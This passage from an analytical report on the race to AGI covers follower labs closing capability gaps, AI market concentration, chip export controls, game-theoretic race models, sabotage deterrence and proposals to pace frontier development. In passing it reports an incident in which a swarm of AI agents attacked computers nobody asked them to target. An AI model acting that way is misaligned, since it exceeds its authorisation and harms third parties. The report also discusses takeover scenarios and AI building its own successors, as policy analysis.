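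Theft has so far featured less in the public record. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Stealing a model would close the gap much faster than stealing documents, but the theft might stay secret.

Followers also need less computing to reach a similar level. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵, which it labels speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. Better chips and published improvements in training account for some of the saving, and distillation may too.

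### Chips, power and export controls

A follower that can train a good model cheaply may still lack the chips to run it for many users. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the model's weights partly solves this problem, because other organisations can then run the model on their own machines.

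Chips are distributed far more unequally than good models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it identified, and China about 15%. The data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and companies have built a great deal since.

American policy is one reason for the difference. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them, though not consistently. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, one generation behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

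Smuggling weakens export controls by an unknown amount. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. PBS News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was taking place.

China has an advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States and adds new capacity faster, which partly makes up for its less efficient chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a large system from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's comparable system but used almost four times the electricity. A country with spare power can accept that, provided it can make enough chips. American companies have the chips but often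 wait years for a connection to the grid.

This inequality would matter more after AGI than it does now, because chips would set the size of each country's AI workforce.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All these gaps are between released models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

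When companies hold models back, the gap between their public models is misleading. Suppose the leader uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it, and the follower waits only one month. If their releases are five months apart, the real gap is ten months. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, the follower would seem to catch up while falling further behind. The real gap could also be smaller than it looks, since outsiders know even less about Chinese companies' unreleased models.

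Epoch AI's public list of records has OpenAI in the lead from December until June 2026, but Anthropic was ahead in one important skill that spring. The list does not include Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on developing attacks against browser software, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better on another set of hacking problems, so Anthropic's lead was not general.

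Companies do AI research with their internal models, so if a feedback loop began to widen one company's lead, it would show up inside that company first. It would show up in public scores months later, if at all.

### Which premises the gaps can test

The public data bear mainly on A2 (one actor reaches AGI with a real lead) and A4 (diffusion does not close the gap in time). A2 looks doubtful for any single company, because OpenAI and Anthropic are too close to tell which is ahead. It is more plausible for the United States as a whole, which has led China by months. The evidence against A4 is that followers have matched every record up to early 2026, usually within five to ten months. That is fast enough to erode most commercial advantages, but it would not stop a leader that needed only three months to do something irreversible.

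The same delay also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. A seven-month delay meant a gap of 3.5 points when the record rose by 6 points a year, and it means a gap of 8 points now that the record rises by 14 points a year.

No benchmark can test whether a leader could turn its lead into power that others cannot resist (A5). The data also cannot show how far AI that does AI research would widen a lead (A3), since leaders and followers both still rely on human researchers. Followers may not be able to keep catching up in the same way, because they have done so while leaders published research, let staff move freely and sold access to their best models. A company or government that believed it was about to gain a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to stop all three, and without access to its models, followers could not distil them.

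## Would the first company capture the whole market?

A technical lead of a few months can be worth a lot or almost nothing, depending on what buyers can get elsewhere. OpenAI had such a lead in 2023. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that, at the end of that year, OpenAI had 39% of the generative AI market, Microsoft had 30%, and Google had 7%. Microsoft was selling products built on OpenAI's models. Less than a year later, 16 laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, and by the summer of 2026 Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI. OpenAI did not keep its early lead in this market, although none of its products was AGI.

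### The price of a $50 task

Suppose a person does a task for $50, and AI does it equally well for $2 of computing. Each task given to AI saves $48, and the price determines how the buyer and supplier split that saving. If there is only one supplier, it can charge almost $50, because the buyer's only alternative is to pay a person. If two suppliers have equally good models, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls towards $2. If one supplier's model makes more mistakes, and checking its work costs the buyer $10, the buyer spends $12 even when that supplier sells at cost. The supplier with the better model can therefore charge about $12.

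Changing suppliers costs money too. If a customer buys 500,000 tasks a year and would have to spend $2 million on new software and training to switch, the switching cost is $2 a task over two years. The leader can then charge this customer about $14 a task.

| Situation | Price | Supplier's margin | Buyer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | Almost $50 | About $48 | Almost nothing |
| Two equal suppliers | About $2 | Almost nothing | About $48 |
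| Rival's work needs $10 of checking | About $12 | About $10 | About $38 |
| Same, and switching costs $2 a task | About $14 | About $12 | About $36 |

How much the leader can charge depends on how much worse its rival is at the particular task, which may have little to do with how many months the rival is behind. A model that trails by half a year in advanced mathematics may be just as good at processing invoices. The price of human work also limits what the leader can charge. If people who had lost work to AI offered to do the task for $30, even a company with no AI rival could not charge more.

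The example leaves out the cost of developing the models. If two equal suppliers each spend $10 billion a year on development and sell at $2 a task, each loses $10 billion a year. Eventually one of them has to leave, merge or find something it does better. A leader charging $12 breaks even at a billion tasks a year. Low prices today could therefore be a stage on the way to a monopoly, as they were for some internet companies.

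### What could make one supplier win

Markets tend towards a single supplier when being bigger lets a company offer a cheaper or better product than its rivals. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with search engines and social networks, where the biggest company had an advantage because fixed costs were large, users attracted other users, companies learned from users' data, and people were reluctant to switch.

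AI's fixed costs are large, and spending on compute for the leading models had been roughly tripling every year. If costs grow faster than the market, fewer companies can afford to compete. Korinek and Vipra could not tell in 2024 which would grow faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026, to an annual rate of $105 billion. So far the market has grown enough to support at least two large suppliers. Rich newcomers can also still enter. Elon Musk's xAI built one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding.

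Falling unit costs help the leader less in AI than in most software. A software company can serve another customer for almost nothing, but an AI company needs chips for every answer. The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of revenue, though this includes research. Fast growth also made computing more expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the company spent $5 billion that quarter on capacity ordered at short notice, which costs much more than capacity reserved for several years. A company that suddenly won all its rivals' customers would have the same problem on a larger scale.

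Learning from users is also a fairly weak advantage. Someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour joins, and Korinek and Vipra say that user data is not the main source of better models. If extra data soon stops helping, that may even favour the company that is behind. The feedback loop in AI research is a more serious concern, and they warn that it could produce a large monopoly. Search engines and social networks had no equivalent, so we can learn little from their history about how strong this loop would be.

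The evidence on switching between models is mixed. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model, which suggests that they were mainly trying out the others. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they handled under 30% of the text on OpenRouter, so buyers were evidently paying for something the scores did not measure.

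PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, but switching costs persist. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which customers have built into their systems for testing and releasing software. Some customers are more willing to switch. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). AI may also reduce switching costs, since it is now good at the kind of programming needed to connect a company's software to a different model.

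### Revenues and prices in 2026

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its accounts are public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding share-based pay and charitable donations, the company made a 15% profit. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web.

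These revenues are hard to compare because both companies sell partly through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and they may count those sales differently. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, an AI company may record either $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, or only $80 of revenue. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic is understood to use the first method for some sales and OpenAI the second.

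How companies count sales through partners affects their apparent market shares. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October. The earlier figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. In late November, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion. That gives Anthropic about 62% of the two companies' combined revenue using OpenAI's lower figure, and about 54% using the higher one. Google sells its models as part of a much larger business, so outsiders can't calculate its share in the same way.

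The market for language models as a whole has become less concentrated. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal companies score 2,000. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal companies to five. American competition authorities still consider any market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Some kinds of work also have fewer suppliers than others. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that a small number of companies dominated programming, translation, and legal and health tasks on OpenRouter in 2025. A company could therefore become the only serious supplier to one profession without taking the rest of the market.

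The price of any given level of ability has fallen steeply. Demirer and colleagues estimate that by late 2025, a model as good as the best of 2023 cost about a thousandth as much. Yet the average price customers paid per unit of text hardly changed in 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Du likewise finds steep price falls for cheap and mid-range models but no clear trend for the most advanced. These findings roughly match what the $50 task would suggest, which is that competition removes the profit from whatever several companies can do, and a leader can charge extra only for what its rivals still do badly.

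Even for Anthropic, the leader, price cuts and contract discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before, or roughly 3.5% of sales. Large buyers can bargain, and Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that five customers provided about a quarter of the company's revenue in the first nine months of the year. Still, by September the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, so few important ones can have left.

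### Where the profit collects

Most of the $48 saving on each task may go to the chipmaker rather than to the AI company or its customer. Suppose two AI companies have equally good models, but there are only enough chips to do half the tasks that buyers want. Neither company can take the other's customers by cutting its price, because it has no spare chips to serve them. The price of a task rises towards $50, and the two companies bid against each other for chips until the chipmaker gets most of the saving.

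Something like this has happened with Nvidia, which had few competitors to hold its prices down. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that it had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion and its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua. That profit was 56% of its revenue and nearly four times Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter.

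Nvidia's position is not permanent either, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also profit from AI companies by renting them computers, taking a cut when they sell those companies' models, and owning shares in them. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through these three companies' marketplaces, although all three compete with it for users. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud alone. Its commitments total $895 billion, most of it for computing over the next two decades. It is also building dedicated data centres to depend less on expensive short-term capacity.

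Further down the chain, profits depend on how easily buyers can switch suppliers. By December 2025, 90 companies were running models for customers on OpenRouter, and at least ten of them offered each of the 14 most widely hosted open-weight models. With so many sellers of the same product, few can charge much above cost. Companies that make applications, such as software for lawyers, do better when they can choose among several good models. If only one model is good enough, its owner can raise the price or sell a competing application.

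The first company to build AGI would face the same bargaining. It might have no rival in models, but if it needed another company's chips to run them, the chipmaker could demand much of the gain. AGI might help it design its own chips, but it would still need someone's factory to make them.

### Keeping the best system in-house

So far the leader has been selling AI by the task. In a stronger version of the winner-take-all claim, it sells older models and keeps the best one for itself. It then uses that model to outcompete companies in other industries, which would let it earn all the profit from a drug or a film instead of a fee for helping to make one. Keeping the model private would also make it much harder to distil.

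In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's central plan as "closing the loop", or having AI develop its own successors, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails. In November, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. Shareholders would have little power to make Anthropic sell a model it preferred to keep because, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust can appoint a majority of the board.

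Finance offers a small precedent. The investment firm Renaissance Technologies closed its Medallion fund to new outside investors in 1993 and kept its trading methods secret. It became extremely profitable but did not take over finance. The firm limited the fund to roughly $10 billion because larger trades would have moved prices against it, which restricted how much it could earn from better forecasts.

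An AI company entering other industries would face different limits in each. It could start selling software, advertising or market research almost immediately. To sell a new drug, it would need laboratories, patients willing to join trials, a factory and a regulator's approval. To run a bank, it would need a licence and capital. Most American states bar non-lawyers from owning law firms, but Arizona allows it and in 2025 licensed a firm owned by the accountants KPMG. Waymo is perhaps the closest existing case, since it belongs to Google's parent company and runs taxis with its own driving system. It began as a project in 2009 and first offered driverless rides to the general public in 2020. It still needs vehicles, depots and permits for each new area.

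Money would remove some of these obstacles. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and by Parekh's figures investors valued the company at about $1.2 trillion in November. It could get licences, factories and customers by buying established companies, often with its own shares. But $146.6 billion would build only about seven advanced chip factories at $20 billion each, and they would take years to finish.

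Withholding the best model is also expensive. Anthropic's commitments average about $45 billion a year over twenty years, so it needs a large income while it builds other businesses. Its customers would know it might become their competitor, which would give them a reason to buy elsewhere. If a rival released an equally good model six months later, every drug company and insurer could use that instead. The plan works best when the lead lasts longer than it takes to enter an industry. Entering the software industry might take a few months, but entering the drug industry usually takes many years.

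The leader could also give its best model only to selected partners. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4. A few months' head start meant little then, but with AGI it could determine which companies survive. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing a rule from public utilities, which must offer similar customers the same terms.

### What a government could do about it

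Competition law is poorly suited to stopping the first company to build AGI from monopolizing the market. American law allows a monopoly gained by making a better product, but forbids keeping rivals out by unfair means, such as paying distributors not to carry their products. Companies generally have no duty to sell to competitors, so one that built AGI and kept it for itself might not break competition law.

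The courts are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and a judge decided on remedies in September 2025, nearly five years later. That is longer than the period from ChatGPT's release to December 2026. Google had to share some search data with competitors and stop making exclusive deals, including for its Gemini AI app, but it kept its Chrome browser. The judge was reluctant to go further partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google. Emergency orders are faster. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority told Meta to suspend terms that would have shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp, while it continued to investigate.

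If the leader tried to buy its way into other industries, governments could use merger law to block large takeovers. But companies have found ways around it. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology without buying the company.

Governments can also be customers. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label meant to keep it out of defence work. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to cooperate. Anthropic sued, and the dispute was unresolved when it filed its prospectus in October. The company's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third, so losing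 government business did not do it serious harm. The threat of compulsion matters more, because finding other customers does not protect a company from it.

A government could take partial or full control instead. In August 2025 the United States acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. A month later the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order after seven weeks. Even a small state can therefore seize control of a technology company very quickly, but a foreign government can punish it for doing so.

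A government that took over an AI company would also risk losing the researchers, who could resign. AGI would reduce that risk. If the AI did most of the research, the government would need only the trained model, the data centres and enough people to run them. Or it could restrict the company's chips or electricity without taking it over. No company could hide data centres on the scale that Anthropic has ordered, and they all stand on some government's territory.

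Knowing when to act is harder, because a company that keeps its best model private may be the only one that knows what the model can do. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators continuous access to their work, as banks do with supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have influence only because the law requires banks to admit them. Karpf wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer and competition law, to use its existing powers more. In October the FTC confirmed that it had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported, but its inquiry concerned consumer protection, not market power.

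A government might not want to restrain the leading company. The White House sees American AI companies as competitors in a race with China, and breaking up the strongest one could look like helping China. The US government might prefer to leave the company intact and demand a share of its power through military contracts, early access to its models or a seat on its board.

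## Does the argument justify a race?

If two rival governments or companies both expect the first to reach AGI to dominate the other, each has a reason to hurry and spend less on safety, even if being first would bring only a head start. That belief is enough to start a race, even though the economic and military evidence leaves the size of the advantage in doubt.

### A game with two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game in which two countries each choose once between a baseline programme and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Neither knows what the other will choose, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The first gets a payoff of A, and the second gets B, which is above zero because the technology spreads. If both choose the same programme,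 each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added risk of misuse, loss of control and war.

Abraham and colleagues do not specify the values. Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 25% and c is 10. A cautious country facing an accelerating rival then has an expected payoff of 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 − 10 = 30. The table gives Country 1's expected payoff first in each cell.

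| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Whatever Country 2 does, Country 1 gets more by accelerating: 70 instead of 60, or 50 instead of 30. Country 2 is in the same position, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would have had 60 if they had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

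(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before it pays the cost of the added risk. Here it is 20.

If c is 30 instead of 10, a country that accelerates alone gets only 50, less than the 60 it gets if both hold back. Each country therefore does best to hold back if its rival holds back, and to accelerate if its rival accelerates. Both outcomes are now stable, though each country gets only 30 if both accelerate. Which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

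In the same example, a false belief can start a race. Suppose the first country would really get 65 and the second 55. Accelerating alone would then gain a country only 2.5 and lose it 10, so mutual restraint would be stable. If both governments believe the figures are 100 and 20, they accelerate anyway, and each ends up with 50 instead of 60. One mistaken government may be enough, because a rival that knows the true figures but expects it to accelerate gets 50 by accelerating too and 47.5 by holding back.

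### Why shared danger may not stop a race

In this game, even a very large danger does not end the race by itself. If c rises to 1,000, a country whose rival is already accelerating expects −940 if it joins in and −960 if it does not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues more generally that a catastrophe shared by all the players cancels out when each compares its options.

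This result assumes that a second accelerated programme adds no danger to the first, though Abraham and colleagues say they could relax that assumption. Suppose the added danger lowers each country's payoff by 25, on top of the original 10. Two accelerating countries would then get 25 each, and a country with a racing rival would do better to hold back and get 30.

Restraint is also easier when companies can react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of safety research. If one company pauses, the other alone determines that gap, and it may stop too because a disaster would also end its own profits. The companies race when the risk is low, and may either race or hold back when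 it is intermediate. When the risk is high, racing all the time is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research favours restraint because it shortens pauses.

Repetition changes the two-country game in a similar way. Suppose AGI could arrive in any round, and the countries agree to hold back unless one cheats, after which both accelerate permanently. Ignoring payoffs before AGI arrives, a country that cheats gets 70 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it arrives later, while keeping the agreement is worth 60. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if AGI has more than a 50% chance of arriving before the other side reacts. If that chance is 5% each month, the agreement holds when each side can detect cheating within a month. If detection takes two years, AGI has a 71% chance of arriving first, and the agreement fails.

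A country has more to gain by cheating on an agreement to hold back if accelerating its programme also lets it sell better products each year. The agreement is easier to keep if countries earn more in the meantime by all holding back than by all racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in both models. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a company can hide its internal progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic already have internal AI models far ahead of their public ones, so the delay in responding is an obstacle in practice.

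### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how much safety a team gives up in order to win. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its care, wins, and its level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. All the teams share the same level of enmity, *e*. At zero, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at one, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

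If two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader can take a level of care of up to Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, with a maximum of one. If it took more, the follower would rather cut its own safety and overtake than let the leader win. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the AI has a 20% chance of being safe. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 40%.

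Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found mixed effects. States that discover they are far apart in the race compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, openness made the race safer, except when the race was highly decisive.

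*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, models how the number of competitors affects the race. It assumes that companies see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic for everyone. In the model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more of them enter, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

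With enough competitors, companies race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster that costs every company 100, and otherwise earns the winner 100. Winning is worth −20 on average and a rival's win is worth −60, so a company that cannot stop the race would still rather be in it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see merit in having fewer companies with more resources each, and in a cautious public project. Consolidation would weaken the competition that has kept AI prices down, though. In the researchers' model, a company also has a reason to slow down first. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if one company credibly commits to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down as well.

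### Striking before the race is lost

A country that expects to lose can also try to stop the leader. Suppose a follower has a 20% chance of reaching AGI first, and being first is worth 100. If losing would leave it poorer but secure, an outcome worth 40, waiting has an expected value of 52. If losing would mean permanent subjection, worth zero, the expected value of waiting falls to 20. An attack worth 30, after allowing for the risk of war, would be better than waiting only in the second case. By talking of permanent dominance, the leader could therefore help to provoke an attack.

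*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to use this threat to keep the peace. It is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage it, first by spying and launching cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. They also warn against a crash programme to build superintelligence, because rivals would notice it and might attack it.

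The comparison with nuclear deterrence has several weaknesses. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice. Here a state would have to strike first, when it judged that a rival's AI was about to become too powerful. That is hard to judge, because satellites can find a data centre but cannot measure the model inside it. Sabotage may also only delay the rival, which can keep copies of the model elsewhere and buy new chips. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme. The victim might also retaliate, and bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power. Finally, a leader that expects sabotage has another reason to hide its progress and finish quickly.

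Followers may still consider sabotage even if it would make a poor system of deterrence. Measures short of attack can also be dangerous. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in Paris in which former officials, academics and AI researchers played the great powers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely.

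### The case for staying ahead of China

Many supporters of a race accept that it is dangerous but think losing it would be worse. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for AI, and that democracies' main advantage is their lead in compute. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. On this view, a democracy that stopped alone would still face the risks of AGI, but an authoritarian state would be managing them.

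A lead can also leave room for caution. In an interview with ChinaTalk in February 2025, Amodei said that he still worried about racing, but that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing. The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* supports his reasoning, because a larger lead allows more care. With enmity at 0.5, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the chance of a safe AI from 40% to 60%. But if the export controls that widened the lead also raised enmity to 1, the chance would fall to 30%.

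Critics question how much is at stake. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that a small lead in models falls far short of military domination, and that China would react to American dominance just as Americans would react to China's. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Who reaches AGI first matters much less if nobody can control the result. When a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024, the physicist Max Tegmark replied that it would be a suicide race (Tegmark's *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*).

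### How the race story spread

The American idea of an AI race with China dates from 2017, when China announced a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies used the idea. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an AGI Manhattan Project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors. Scale AI and the software company Palantir invoked China when they pressed for more military spending on AI, and won large defence contracts.

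Companies have used the same argument for opposite policies. Anthropic cites China as a reason for tighter export controls, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025, Wang ran a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. Less than two months later, he and his co-authors warned against seeking dominance.

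Interested parties can promote a true claim, so this history does not refute the claim of a race. China's actions are better evidence. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main national strategy for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The government has not pooled the country's compute for an AGI project, although the heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Transformer has connections of its own, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's export controls.

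If Beijing mainly wants wide adoption of AI, it may be willing to accept the baseline, and American efforts to win a race could push China into one. But China could change its plans quickly, and wide adoption could still make it a strong economic and military competitor.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei's September essay proposed "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI's abilities without stopping it, so that safety work can catch up. Besides the recent acceleration, Amodei gave as a reason an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. The plan has three steps:

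- companies admit outside evaluators, with access like that of employees;
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way;
- democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. The Chicago model suggests that rivals might welcome common rules partly because the rules relieve each of them of the pressure to cut safety.

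In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asked Congress for a law requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace frontier development and set a speed limit to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Under the limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei still rejects a full pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that safe development is possible.

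Anthropic has begun with smaller steps. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and that it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Six weeks is about twice the lead that Anthropic had over OpenAI on the Epoch index in August, so Anthropic could lose first place because of the delay.

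Some critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if humans lose control after six more generations of models, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei also wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices pressure competitors to copy them. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals then copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices.

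Other critics distrust the company proposing the slowdown. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Rules that new companies struggle to meet could also protect established ones. A law that applied equally to all large developers would answer part of this objection, as long as those developers did not write it.

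Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, fears that pacing would give away the American lead, while TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called pacing a "Cold War tactic". If American companies slowed to half speed and Chinese ones did not slow at all, a five-month lead would last ten months. It would probably last longer, because followers learn from the leader's models and would have less to copy. Amodei hopes that tighter export controls would slow China too, but he also wants China to agree to limits that others can verify. China has less reason to agree if it believes that the limits exist to keep it behind. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

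## How much white-collar work can AI do now?

The argument about office work does not depend on who reaches AGI first. Premise B2 is that the tasks AI does well enough make up most of what many office workers do, and B3 is that employers automate those tasks within a few years. The figures people cite for these premises measure different things. Preparing a company's monthly sales-tax return, for example, is exposed if AI could make the task much faster. AI succeeds at it on a benchmark if experts judge its return to be at least as good as an accountant's. It completes a paid project if a client would accept the return. AI is in use only if some company has it prepare returns. A task can be exposed for years before any company changes how it does the work.

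### Exposure

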